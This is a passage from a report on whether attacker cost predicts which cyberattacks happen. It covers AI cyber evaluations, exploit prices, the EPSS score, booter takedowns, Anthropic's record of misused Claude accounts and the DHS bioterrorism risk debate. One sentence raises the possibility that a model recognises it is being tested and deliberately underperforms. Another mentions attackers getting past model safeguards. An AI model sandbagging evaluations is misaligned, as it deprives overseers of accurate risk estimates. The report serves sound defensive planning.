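Oberti and colleagues proposed adjusting the weights to match what people are doing. Their prototype searched Twitter for posts about engine tampering and used views and interactions to estimate which methods were popular. It rated physical reprogramming as highly feasible when it used all the posts, but put attacks through the car's diagnostic port ahead when it used only recent ones, which suggests that a fixed table can be out of date within a few years. Online popularity is also a proxy, and it only works for people who post about their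 methods, so the team kept the standard's weights for thieves and other outsiders, few of whom do.

### Expected cost per success

Software can retry a failed attack many times, so a low success rate is less reassuring than it looks. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* recommends reporting the *expected cost per success*, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This equals the average cost per attempt divided by the success rate. Irregular gives two examples from its tests of a leading model.

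| Task | Success rate | Average cost of a run | Average cost of a successful run | Expected cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit a misused encryption scheme | 1.7% | $3.81 | $2.87 | $224 |
| Exploit a published flaw and move through a network | 4.16% | $40.18 | $7.15 | $965 |

At a success rate of 1.7%, one success on the encryption task costs $224 on average, which most criminals can afford. Someone who spends $224 has just under a two in three chance of at least one success, and would need to spend about $670 to raise the chance to 95%.

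The cost figures depend on when the tester stops a failing run. Successful runs cost less because they end at the goal, while failed runs continue to a step limit, which was 100 for the encryption task and 1,000 for the network task. An attacker could stop sooner. Suppose, for illustration, that every successful run on the network task would still have succeeded under a limit of $10 a run. The cost per success would have been at most about $240, instead of $965.

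An estimate based on a handful of successes is also very uncertain. Irregular does not give the number of runs, but one success in 24 would produce a rate of 4.16%. If that was the result, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 0.1% to 21%, and the cost per success could be between about $190 and $38,000. Planners should ask for the number of successes before they rely on such a figure.

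Irregular treats a task that a model has never solved as a likely limit of its ability, provided that the testers tried hard enough. It wants testers to report what they spent, because a task that remains unsolved after $10,000 is very different from one abandoned after $2. By a statistical rule of thumb, if every run has the same chance of success and all of them fail, the tester can be 95% confident that the expected cost per success is more than about a third of the money spent. Spending $10,000 without success therefore suggests a cost above roughly $3,300, while spending $2 suggests only that the cost is above about $0.67.

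#### When a failed attempt has consequences

Cost is a suitable measure for attackers who have many possible targets, can try repeatedly and lose little when they fail. Irregular warns against relying on it for a skilled group, often working for a state, that is targeting one particular live system. A failed attempt can alert the defenders, cause a political dispute or permanently close the route, so the chance of succeeding within a few tries matters more than the cost.

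Planners can add the price of failure to the calculation:

cost per success = (cost of a run + chance of failure × cost of a failure) ÷ success rate

If each failed run on the encryption task cost the attacker another $10, for example in lost accounts, the cost per success would rise from $224 to about $800, because each success takes almost 60 runs.

A bigger budget can't guarantee success if failed runs can lead the owners to fix the flaw. If each failed run has a 5% chance of doing so (another invented figure), the attacker succeeds before the fix only about one time in four, whatever the budget.

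### The cost differential

The cost differential score that Rodriguez and colleagues proposed measures how much AI lowers the cost of each bottleneck stage. The basket that they assembled from recorded cases contains seven types of attack:

- phishing
- malware, including ransomware
- denial of service, which floods a system with traffic
- man-in-the-middle attacks, which intercept communications
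- SQL injection, which smuggles commands into a website's database
- cross-site scripting, which plants malicious code in web pages
- zero-day attacks, which use flaws that the software's makers don't know about

They favoured attacks that were common, harmful and likely to benefit from AI. Their records included the Gemini activity of known hacking groups from more than 20 countries. This grounds the selection in real behaviour, but Google has no such records for attackers who run an open-weight model on their own computers.

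The method is to test, for each bottleneck, how much time AI saves, how reliably it does the job, how much expertise the user still needs and how easily it can repeat the job against other targets. Rodriguez and colleagues gave Gemini 2.0 Flash up to 30 commands for each of their 50 challenges. It solved 11: both trivial ones, 4 of the 8 easy ones, 4 of the 28 medium ones and 1 of the 12 hard ones. It succeeded 40% of the time at evading detection, 30% at developing malware, 11% at reconnaissance and 6% at exploiting flaws. Evaluators had paid more attention to exploitation, where the model did worst, than to evasion, where it did best.

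Later models have scored higher. By November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro had solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges, up from 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models, according to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). It solved none of 13 new challenges that required a complete attack with several stages, and Google judged that the model did not add enough to high-impact attacks to reach the company's threshold for severe harm.

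That finding is also dated. By mid-2026 Irregular was testing models on real phones, databases and networks, with no planted flaws and no hints about where to look. In one test, a model combined several flaws into a new chain and accessed private information on a phone. Some models completed full attacks, while others found real flaws but could not reach the objective.

Google counted a challenge as solved if one attempt succeeded, and it made between 10 and 200 attempts depending on the model and the difficulty. The result therefore depends on the testing budget. A challenge with a 1.7% success rate per attempt has a 16% chance of counting as solved after 10 attempts and a 97% chance after 200. A cost per success would distinguish a challenge that took 10 attempts to solve from one that took 200.

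The method is weakest at converting test results into savings. Rodriguez and colleagues published solve rates and a heat map of where AI might reduce costs, but no dollar figure for what the model would save an attacker. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google used its challenges to judge the average saving a model offers attackers, and its cybersecurity experts then decided whether the model had crossed the threshold. A planner can use the method to see which stages AI is changing, but must still estimate the size of the change.

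### What exploits sell for

Attackers can buy some tools instead of making them, so a planner estimating the cost of an attack should use whichever is lower, the price of the tool or the cost of making it.

Market prices reflect demand as well as difficulty. If a phone becomes more popular, an exploit for it can become more expensive even though it is no harder to develop. An exploit can also sell for less than it cost to develop, because the seller may have several customers. A hypothetical seller who spends $100,000 developing an exploit makes a profit by selling it to ten buyers for $15,000 each. An estimate based on development cost would rule out a criminal with $20,000, who could afford to buy it. Exclusive rights would cost much more than $15,000.

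Changes in price are hard to interpret for the same reason. A drop may mean that exploits have become easier to make, or that buyers have lost interest because the software has fallen out of use. Planners should look for evidence of easier development, such as a new tool or a removed defence, before they treat a drop in price as a sign of more attacks.

Advertised prices also need care, because a broker's figure is an offer, often the maximum for a tool that works reliably on the latest version. The bounties that companies pay for reported flaws are easier to find out. Since underground markets seem to pay about as much or more, a bounty gives a rough minimum for what criminals would pay for the flaw. Criminal buyers also risk being cheated by a seller they can't sue, or dealing with an undercover police officer. An estimate of the attacker's cost should add these risks to the price.

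An exploit is only part of an attack. In the survey of Google's experts, weaponisation and exploitation together took 46% of the resources on average, so an attacker who got both for free would still have needed more than half of the resources.

### Where the estimates go wrong

An error that halves the estimated cost of every attack doesn't change their ranking. The common errors can change it because they affect some attacks much more than others.

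Counting only model fees understates what an attack costs. On Irregular's encryption task, if a person spent ten minutes setting up and checking each run, at $30 an hour, that would add $5 to a run that costs $3.81 and raise the cost per success from $224 to about $520. The more an attack needs besides the model, the more the fees understate its cost, so ranking by fees puts complicated attacks too close to simple ones. Getting past a model's safeguards also adds to the cost, through lost time, failed requests and closed accounts, and tests run without those safeguards leave this out.

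Testing without live defenders also understates what attacks cost, especially against well-guarded targets. Irregular's newer tests keep the target systems' automatic defences, such as authentication and the barriers that isolate programs from one another. That is a large improvement on a test with a planted flaw, where the model knows there is something to find. Irregular also avoids flaws with public solutions, which a model may remember from its training data. But automatic defences are no substitute for a security team that notices an intruder and responds. Irregular describes a possible extension in which a model must avoid setting off alarms.

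A third error is to apply an expert's cost to a novice. The $206,700 that Google's experts estimated for weaponisation is about five months' work at $500,000 a year, if nearly all of it is labour. An equally skilled criminal who could earn only $50,000 a year elsewhere gives up a tenth as much income for the same work. A novice could work for the same five months and fail. Analysts who record days and skill separately from dollars can recalculate the cost for each actor. Irregular makes a similar point about AI tools. It says a group that has already built good ones may pay less per attack than the cost measured in testing, while a beginner who can't reproduce the testers' set-up will pay more.

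Other errors make attacks look too expensive. Testers may use a model less skilfully than attackers would, so Irregular suggests leaving a margin for this. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and deliberately do badly. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) discusses this possibility in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Estimates also go out of date. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on tests of more than 30 systems, describes "an extraordinary pace of development". Irregular recommends publishing the amount of text a model processed along with the cost, so that readers can update the figure when prices fall.

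Cost estimates can be too high or too low, so a range reflects the uncertainty better than a single number. The low end should be the cost for a skilled attacker with good tools and an inattentive target, and the high end the cost for a less skilled attacker who faces people watching for intruders. If one attack would cost between $200 and $40,000 and another between $5,000 and $60,000, the ranges overlap too much to rank the attacks by cost.

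## How cost has matched recorded attacks

A planner can test a cost ranking against past attacks. The test needs a list of possible attacks, including those nobody carried out, because a list of actual attacks can't show whether low-cost attacks were more likely to happen. The planner ranks the list and flags attacks using only information available beforehand, then counts the attacks over a fixed period and calculates two shares. *Efficiency* is the share of flagged attacks that happened. *Coverage* is the share of actual attacks that the planner had flagged.

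Suppose, with invented figures, that 40 of 1,000 possible attacks happen. A planner flags the cheapest 200, and 20 of those happen, so efficiency is 10% (20 of 200) and coverage is 50% (20 of 40). Flagging 200 at random would give about 4% and 20%. The cheapest 200 attacks are therefore 2.5 times as likely to happen as the average attack.

### Software flaws

Software flaws provide the best data for this check. MITRE, a non-profit organisation, keeps a numbered list of publicly reported flaws, and security companies run sensors that record attempts to exploit them. By comparing the two, researchers can see which flaws attackers ignored.

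Attackers ignore most software flaws. Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization*, found recorded attempts to exploit 12,243 of 192,035 flaws, or 6.4%, over six and a half years. The Cyentia Institute, a research firm, also put the share at about 6% in *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* (2024). Half of the exploited flaws were attacked at no more than 0.02% of the 100,000 or more organisations in its data, so even an exploited flaw may be unlikely to be used against any one company.

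#### Severity and ease scores

Many organisations decide what to fix first by using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates flaws from 0 to 10. The score combines the damage an attacker could do with how easy the flaw is to exploit. Ease depends on whether the attacker can reach the flaw over a network, how complex the attack is and whether it requires a login. The ease rating is a rough estimate of attacker cost, so comparing it with recorded attacks is a fairly direct test of whether cost can stand in for likelihood.

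In *My Software has a Vulnerability, should I Worry?*, Allodi and Massacci (2013) ran that test as a case-control study. They started with 1,277 flaws that the antivirus company Symantec had seen attackers use. They then drew random samples from three lists of flaws, matched the samples to Symantec's flaws by the kind of damage they allow, and checked how often Symantec had recorded an attack on the sampled flaws.

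| List the flaws came from | Attacked, low CVSS score | Attacked, medium or high score |
|---|---|---|
| All published flaws | 1.4% | 5% |
| Flaws with published demonstration code | 1.3% | 11.8% |
| Flaws in attack kits sold on the black market | 20% | 81.7% |

The score helps a little in the first two rows, but whether a flaw is in a black-market kit matters far more. Kits make an attack cheap for the buyer, which fits the idea that cost drives likelihood, but kit sellers also choose flaws that their customers want to use. The table therefore can't separate the effect of low cost from that of high demand. The 20% figure is based on only ten flaws.

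The ease part of the score did little to distinguish flaws that were attacked from those that weren't, because nearly all of them scored between 8 and 10 on it. For example, 96% of the flaws that attackers used required no login, compared with 95% of all published flaws. The security company Rapid7 reported that 62% of the flaws exploited in the second quarter of 2026 required no action by a victim, up from 53% a year earlier. A planner would need to know what share of all flaws required no action by a victim before concluding that attackers prefer the easy ones.

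Attackers slightly favoured harder flaws. The simplest flaws to exploit made up 57% of those they used, compared with 66% of all published flaws. Flaws of medium complexity that allowed serious damage made up 33% of those they used, but only 8% of all published flaws. Allodi and Massacci suggested that attackers accept extra work when the payoff is larger, as a comparison of cost with gain predicts. Attackers used easy flaws whether the damage was large or small.

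#### Published attack code

Published code is a much clearer sign of lower attacker cost than a good ease score, because someone else has already done the work. In *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)*, Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2019) followed 25,159 flaws for a year after publication. Attackers used 3.7% of them, including 16.5% of those with published demonstration code and 37.1% of those with code built into a ready-made attack tool. These figures imply a rate of about 2.4% for flaws without demonstration code, so attackers were about seven times as likely to use flaws that had it.

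Part of that gap arises because people write attack code for popular software, which attackers would target anyway. The team's statistical model adjusts for this by including the software's maker and the type of flaw. After that adjustment, demonstration code multiplies the odds of an attack by about 4.5, and code in a ready-made tool multiplies them by about 7.4. The odds are about 11 times as high for flaws in Microsoft software, probably because so many people use it. The number and value of victims can therefore matter more than what the code saves the attacker.

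The model's equation gives a 2.3% chance of exploitation within a year for a flaw that lets a remote attacker run code, has four web references, and is in software from a less targeted maker. Demonstration code raises the chance to 9.5%, and adding a ready-made tool raises it to 44%. The same flaw in a Microsoft product has a 21% chance with neither the code nor the tool.

Jacobs and colleagues (2023) showed how well simple rules would have performed in December 2022, when attackers tried to exploit about 4% of all published flaws.

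| Rule for choosing flaws to fix | Share of all flaws chosen | Efficiency | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker needs no account on the system | 70% | 5.1% | 88.1% |
| CVSS score of 9.1 or more | About 15% | 6.1% | 33.5% |
| Code in Metasploit, a ready-made attack tool | About 1% | 60.5% | 14.9% |
| Prediction system, third version | About 15% | 24.1% | 90.4% |

Flaws that attackers can use without an account were barely more likely than average to be attacked. Flaws with exploit code in Metasploit were about 14 times as likely as average to be attacked, but they made up only a seventh of the flaws that attackers tried to use. The prediction system did better than any single rule by combining published exploit code with the software's maker, the flaw's age, online mentions and other signs.

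That system is the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates each flaw's chance of exploitation in the next 30 days. The fifth version came out on 15 June 2026 and covers more than 318,000 flaws. On a scale where random guessing scores about 0.025 and a perfect ranking scores 1, it scored 0.633, compared with 0.514 for the fourth version, according to Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here*. A planner who wants to know how likely attackers are to use a published flaw should start with this score, not a cost estimate. However, *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) notes that the system's operators don't release its data or code, and that it doesn't estimate how much harm an attack would do. EPSS also can't score unpublished flaws or misuses such as voice scams.

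#### More code, but not more attacks

Cheap exploit code has not been enough to cause attacks on most of the flaws it targets. VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploits, counted more than 14,400 exploits for flaws published in 2025. AI-generated code, some of which didn't work, accounted for much of the growth in exploits. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) found that 19% of the 21,667 flaws disclosed in the first half of 2026 already had exploit code. Flashpoint counted 239 flaws under active attack in the same period. Even if all 239 were among the new flaws with code, there would be about 17 flaws with code for each one attackers used.

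VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) identified 495 flaws for which evidence of exploitation first appeared in the first half of 2026. That equalled 1.4% of the number of flaws published in the period, down from 1.9% a year earlier. These shares are lower than the 6% above partly because they count only newly exploited flaws, and many flaws are first attacked years after publication.

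Ransomware gangs also use attacks that are not cheap. More than half of the flaws they used in 2025 first became known because someone was already exploiting them, and about a third still had no public or commercial exploit in January 2026. The gangs or their suppliers must have developed the exploits for those flaws themselves. A ranking based on public exploit code would have put those attacks near the bottom.

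#### What the sensors miss

Most sensors detect attacks by matching them to known patterns, so they miss attacks for which nobody has written a pattern. They sit mainly at the edge of company networks and record little of what happens to cars, medical devices or factory equipment. They also count failed attempts and don't distinguish criminals from researchers running tests. Symantec's records leave out most attacks aimed at a single organisation.

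These gaps probably make cheap attacks look more common, relative to expensive ones, than they are. A cheap attack sent to a million computers will hit a sensor somewhere, while an expensive attack on one ministry may not. Published code lowers the cost of an attack and also helps defenders write patterns to detect it.

### Attacks for hire

Denial-of-service attacks are common, and launching one is cheap and requires no skill. "Booter" websites flood a target with traffic for a customer. Collier, Thomas and colleagues report in *Booting the Booters* (2019) that a month's use typically costs $10 to $20 and that the attacks are strong enough to disrupt a home connection. One site, Webstresser, logged 412,059 attacks in just over four months. The customers include teenagers who want to interrupt an online exam or knock an opponent out of a game.

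Researchers have measured how attacks change when booters, which sell denial-of-service attacks, become harder to use. In December 2018 the FBI seized 15 web addresses, which took seven booters offline, and announced three arrests. Collier and colleagues found that for ten weeks, attacks were 32% below the number predicted from the trend and the season. When a large hacking forum closed its section for booters in October 2016, attacks fell by 30% for 13 weeks.

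A larger operation in December 2022 had a shorter effect. Police seized the web addresses of 48 large services, about half of those then operating. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) found in *Assessing the Aftermath* that attacks fell by 20–40%, but for about six weeks at most. More than half of the seized sites came back, typically within a day, although their new addresses attracted 80–90% fewer visits. A second round of seizures in May 2023 had little effect.

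The closures mainly made working sites harder to find and customers more nervous about using them. British police added to the worry by setting up fake booters that warned people who registered. Nobody can put a monetary value on these effects, so the fall in attacks doesn't give a cost elasticity. But harder access did reduce attacks, and many customers came back once access became easier.

Payment was another obstacle, even though the attacks were still cheap. After PayPal closed accounts linked to booters, only 11% of one large service's PayPal customers switched to paying it in Bitcoin, according to earlier research that Collier and colleagues cite.

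British police also affected the number of attacks without changing their price. From December 2017 to June 2018, they bought Google adverts telling people who searched for booters that such attacks are illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing, while attacks on American targets kept rising. The adverts cost a few thousand pounds. Vu and colleagues report that the effect disappeared soon after the adverts ended. A cost estimate that included only the subscription would have predicted no change.

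Anger can also outweigh cost. After Dutch police led the closure of Webstresser in April 2018, attacks on the Netherlands rose by 146% for four weeks, probably in revenge, while attacks on most other countries fell.

The counts come from decoy computers that attackers unknowingly use to amplify their traffic, and from running totals that booters publish on their own websites. The decoys recorded only about a third of Webstresser's attacks of the type they are designed to catch, and booters have a commercial reason to exaggerate. But the two sets of counts are independent and fell sharply at the same times, so the drops are probably real.

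### How strong the link is for ordinary cybercrime

Cost only loosely predicts attacks by criminals who target many victims for money or amusement. The best measure is the 2019 comparison, in which flaws with published demonstration code were several times more likely to be attacked. Even so, five in six flaws with such code had no recorded attack within a year. About 60% of the flaws that attackers used had no such code in the public archive the researchers checked.

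If a ready-made tool exists for an attack, a planner should therefore take the rate at which similar attacks happen and multiply it by perhaps four to seven. A starting rate of 1% would still give a result below 10%. If there is no public tool, the planner should lower the estimate but not drop the threat. There is less support for adjusting estimates over smaller differences in cost, because the data compare flaws with and without exploit code, not a $200 attack with a $400 one.

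### What attackers use AI for

No record of AI misuse is as complete as the list of software flaws, so planners have to combine weaker evidence. CSET's summary of Goldstein and Sastry's *The PPOu Framework* (2024) gives the three stages as plausibility, performance and observed use. Cost belongs to performance, but only observed use shows that attackers consider a task worth the cost.

Test results and recorded attacks don't always match. If an attack is cheap in tests but rare in practice, a part the tests didn't cover may be hard, the gain may be too small, criminals may not have adopted it yet, or nobody may be recording it. If attackers use AI for something that was hard or expensive in tests, the tests may be out of date or the attackers may value the result more than the planner assumed.

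The most detailed record of observed use comes from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers matched 13,873 observations to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. The table compares some of their results with test results and adds two other uses of AI.

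| Use of AI | Performance in tests | Observed use |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding from security software | 40% success for Gemini 2.0 Flash in early 2025 | 84% of banned accounts |
| Writing malware | 30% success for the same model | 67% of banned accounts |
| Moving through a hacked network | About $965 per success in an Irregular test that also included the break-in | 6.5% of banned accounts |
| Writing phishing emails | Fluent text at very low cost | Some use, but no clear rise in phishing reports in 2023 |
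| Fooling image recognition with subtly altered pictures | Works in research demonstrations | No documented criminal case by early 2025 |

The first two rows agree well because they cover the tasks the early Google model did best. However, attackers also had good reason to want help with these tasks, since building malicious tools was the most common bottleneck in the survey of Google's experts.

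Moving through a network is a stage of attack that looks cheap in tests but seldom appears in the record. The tests exclude the cost of finding a victim and the risk that defenders notice. Anthropic's record is also limited to what people asked Claude to do, so an attacker who used Claude to write malware and then explored the network by hand would appear only in the malware row.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, expected a jump in phishing after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The FBI did not receive notably more phishing reports in 2023 than in 2022. Another group's count rose gradually until March 2023, then dropped suddenly when Freenom shut down its programme of free web addresses. If the shutdown caused the drop, the cost of web addresses limited phishing more than the cost of writing emails did. The episode supports the link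 between cost and likelihood, provided that planners measure the cost of the step that limits the attack.

Phishing reports are a weak record, however, because many victims don't complain to the police and some never realise that an email caused their loss. Convincing AI-written emails may raise less suspicion, so the reports could miss the attacks that AI improves. The figures also predate most of today's models.

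Thousands of research papers have studied altered pictures that fool image recognition, but Lukošiūtė and Swanda found no documented case of criminals using the technical version of the method to cause harm. People who want to fool a camera can wear a mask instead. An attack is unlikely when there is a cheaper way to reach the same goal, even if the attack itself costs little.

Some recorded attacks were costly. In November 2025, Anthropic reported an espionage campaign in which the attackers had connected Claude to hacking tools and built software that let it carry out many stages of an intrusion by itself. They broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. Anthropic doesn't say how much the campaign cost, but the group had to design and run a system that most of the accounts Anthropic banned didn't have. The group used 30 techniques, about as many as each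 of dozens of accounts that Anthropic rated as medium risk, so counting techniques would not have singled it out.

AI has also made it cheaper to find flaws, but there is little sign so far of more attacks on them. VulnCheck traced 1,061 flaws published in the first half of 2026 to AI-assisted discovery and found that attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same as the overall rate. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for using its strongest model defensively, had produced more than 23,000 findings, of which 126 had become published flaws and attackers had used one. These counts mostly cover flaws that defenders found, because criminals who find flaws with AI have no reason to report them.

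Attackers may be moving faster, even if they are not exploiting more flaws. The median time from a flaw's publication to its first known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* (2026). The data don't show how much of the drop is due to AI.

#### One developer's view

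Anthropic can study only the people it catches. Guru and colleagues also left out banned accounts whose activity they couldn't describe in enough detail, which probably skews the sample toward long, elaborate cases. Attackers who use another company's model, or run an open-weight model on their own computers, don't appear at all. Attackers who expect a ban have a reason to choose those options, so the most careful ones may be missing.

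Anthropic's risk score adds points for the attacker's profile, the help the model gave, and the actual or possible harm. Because it adds these points instead of multiplying them, an account can score highly without a known victim. The score measures how worrying an account is, not how likely its attack is to succeed, so planners shouldn't use it as a likelihood.

An attacker's technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of the risk score. This suggests that skill, which effort scores treat as a large part of attacker cost, is now a weaker indicator of what an attacker can do with AI.

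The share of accounts in the record that Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months of the year to 56% in the second. Better detection may explain some of the rise. But attackers also asked for more help with work inside networks they had already entered, such as listing user accounts and automatically sending out stolen data, and less help with developing malware. An attack stage that is cheap in tests and rare in last year's record may therefore be one that attackers have only begun to adopt, so a planner should look at the trend as well as the total before ranking it low.

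## Attackers who adapt to the defender

A record of past attacks shows how often attackers chose a method while certain defences were in place. If a planner uses that record to decide where to add defences, attackers can respond by *substitution*, which means switching to another method or target when the first becomes harder. Engineers who estimate earthquake risk don't face this problem, because strengthening one bridge doesn't make an earthquake more likely at another. US officials faced it when they tried to rank bioterrorism threats with a method from nuclear engineering.

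### The 2006 bioterrorism assessment

In April 2004, a presidential directive told the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to assess biological threats regularly to guide spending on biological defence. DHS hired the Battelle Memorial Institute, a research contractor, and completed the first assessment in 2006. According to *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008), the assessment ranked 28 biological agents by combining experts' probability estimates with computer estimates of the harm.

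The probabilities went into an event tree with 18 stages, a diagram in which each stage of an attack, such as the terrorists' choice of target or agent, branches into its possible outcomes. A reviewer for the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, compared using the tree to starting at its root and picking a branch at random at every junction until reaching a number of deaths.

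Engineers developed the method to study accidents in nuclear power plants. In a 2006 briefing that DHS (2008) attached to its reply to critics, Richard Denning of Battelle described the move from reactor accidents to bioterrorism as generally straightforward. But terrorists choose their targets, unlike a reactor valve that sticks by accident.

### Choices treated as chance

In 2008, a National Research Council committee delivered a review that DHS had requested. One chapter, *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, objects that Battelle modelled terrorists' decisions as random events whose probabilities did not depend on how much harm the attack would do. Terrorists who want to cause harm would take that into account. DHS quotes the committee's draft as saying that the probability of an attacker's choice "should be an output of analysis, not an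 input".

Treating an attacker's choice as random can understate the risk. Suppose a group can carry out any one of three attacks, with expected damage of $10 million, $40 million and $100 million, allowing for failures. Experts think the group will probably prefer something simple, so they give the attacks probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. The expected damage is then $5 million + $12 million + $20 million = $37 million. But if the group wants to do as much damage as possible, it will choose the third attack, and the expected damage is $100 million.

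The fixed probabilities also distort the value of defences. Blocking the $100 million attack moves the group to the $40 million attack, which saves $60 million rather than the $20 million the fixed probabilities imply. Blocking the $10 million attack saves nothing, rather than $5 million.

Parnell and colleagues, who all sat on the committee, apply a similar argument to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Experts would have given a small probability to the choice of the World Trade Center and another to the choice of planes as weapons. Multiplying these by the number of deaths would have made the risk look insignificant. This is partly a result of detail, since any scenario becomes improbable if the analyst describes it closely enough, and adding up all the scenarios restores the total. Their objection is stronger where the probabilities leave out what the attackers want, because adding up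 scenarios doesn't correct that error.

The committee suggested three replacements. One was a decision tree from the terrorists' point of view, in which they always take the branch with the highest expected damage. Another used game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose. In the third, the defender invests in visible defences, the attacker sees them and picks the most damaging attack, and the defender then limits the damage with whatever is already in place. The defender looks for the investment that makes the attacker's best option least damaging.

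The National Research Council called the three-step model very conservative because it assumes that terrorists will mount the worst attack they can. If they want something other than maximum damage, the defender does better than the model predicts. The committee also criticized the 2006 disease models for being more detailed than the data could support. It advised DHS not to base decisions on the assessment until the department had corrected the problems.

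### The case for keeping probabilities

DHS disagreed. Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, defended the usual formula, in which risk is the chance of an attack, times the chance that it succeeds, times the harm it does. They regarded a probability as a statement of belief given what an analyst knows today. An analyst can estimate the chance of each attack under current defences, then estimate it again when the defences change. For example, they expected equipment that protects airliners from shoulder-fired missiles to deter terrorists from using those missiles.

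They also argued that numbers prevent misunderstandings. In 1951, US intelligence analysts called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, meant odds of 65:35 in favour, but the State Department had understood much lower odds. When Kent asked his co-authors what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20:80 to 80:20.

Attackers may not notice a new defence or change their plans in response, so Ezell and colleagues recommended showing decision-makers the risk before and after the expected reaction. They agreed that game theory and decision trees can help, but argued that no single tool covers terrorism. DHS also reported a poll of seven risk experts, in which five agreed that probabilities and event trees are useful for terrorism and two wanted other methods added. The poll is weak support for the 2006 assessment, because it asked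 about the approach in general and some of the experts may not have known the assessment.

Ezell and colleagues admitted that the chance of attack is the hardest number to estimate. They suggested asking experts for comparisons that use attacker cost as a stand-in for likelihood, such as whether a "dirty bomb" made with hospital material is more likely than a nuclear explosion, given how difficult each would be.

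### When the attacker knows more than the analyst

Gerald Brown, who had served on the committee, and Tony Cox criticized that step in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011). They imagine experts who rank five attacks by difficulty, treating the easiest as the most likely. An attacker who reads the ranking avoids the top two, because the defender will have prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they will probably fail, so he chooses the third. Publishing the ranking therefore makes it wrong, because the attacks at the top never happen.

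A ranking can also become accurate because attackers follow it. If an attacker has no idea what will work and tries whatever the defender's experts consider most likely to succeed, the top-ranked attack happens whether or not the experts were right. A random ranking would have been just as accurate if the attacker had used it instead. Evaluators who publish the number of successful break-ins per dollar for each AI model run a similar risk, since an inexperienced attacker can pick the model at the top.

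Keeping the ranking secret solves only part of the problem, because attackers can do their own research. In Brown and Cox's main example, attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B has a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people. The defender can spend the whole budget on one attack and cut its deaths to 100,000, or split the budget and cut the deaths from either attack to 200,000. The attacker cares only about success, so a defender using a conventional analysis expects attack B and spends the whole budget on it.

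If the attacker can find out beforehand whether B would work, he uses it when it would, which is six times in ten. Otherwise he uses A, which works three times in ten. Spending everything on B saves an expected 540,000 lives, while splitting the budget saves 576,000. If he finds that both attacks would work, he chooses A. The table uses their figures to give the expected deaths under each defence, depending on what the attacker can test.

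| Defence | He can test neither attack | He can test B | He can test both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything on A | 600,000 | 612,000 | 450,000 |
| Everything on B | 60,000 | 180,000 | 342,000 |
| Split between them | 120,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |

Protecting B alone is best only if the attacker can test neither attack. A defender who doesn't know what the attacker can test should split the budget, because its expected loss is then at most 144,000 lives, compared with up to 342,000 if it protects only B. Brown and Cox recommend this kind of choice, which statisticians call robust. The defender lists the probabilities that the facts allow and picks the defence with the smallest worst-case loss. Criminals who attack software can often test their attacks on their own copy of the program.

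In Brown and Cox's own example, testing both attacks raises the chance of a successful attack from 60% to 72%. The chance of an attempt falls from 100% to 72%, because an attacker who learns that neither attack would work doesn't try, but every attempt then succeeds. This is evidence against their suggestion that better-informed attackers may be less dangerous because they sometimes decide not to attack.

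A record of past successes can mislead in a similar way. In another of their hypothetical cases, the defender knows only the top row of this table, while the attackers know the rows below it.

| Attackers | Successes with attack A | Successes with attack B |
|---|---|---|
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |

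Method A succeeds four times as often as method B only because the elite attackers mostly used it. Both groups of attackers do better with B. The defender responds to the overall rates by strengthening the defences against A, which pushes both groups towards B and roughly doubles each group's success rate. Planners should therefore ask who carried out the recorded attacks before treating a high success rate as a sign that a method is easy.

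Ezell replied in a letter that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know, and that nobody had shown that methods based on toy examples would work at full scale. Brown and Cox (2011) answered in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* that analysts can't allow for facts that only the attackers have, and that one counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim. They are right about the counterexample, but it doesn't show how often the usual formula goes wrong in practice.

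The rejoinder offers some evidence from political forecasting. The developers of a US military system for predicting crises found that simple models could reach nearly 80% accuracy largely by predicting that current conflicts would continue and peaceful countries would stay peaceful. Such models miss every new conflict. A threat ranking that assumes next year's attacks will resemble last year's can also score well on past data and miss every change in attackers' methods.

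The two sides are closer than the tone of their exchange suggests, since both accept that probabilities must change when defences do. *Defender–Attacker Decision Tree Analysis to Combat Terrorism* (Garcia and von Winterfeldt, 2016) presents a later method that combines parts of each position. The defender chooses the best option available, but the analyst doesn't assume that the attacker does. For AI misuse, a planner can use a single probability when attackers have few methods to choose from, and should try several when they have many.

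### Where blocked attackers go

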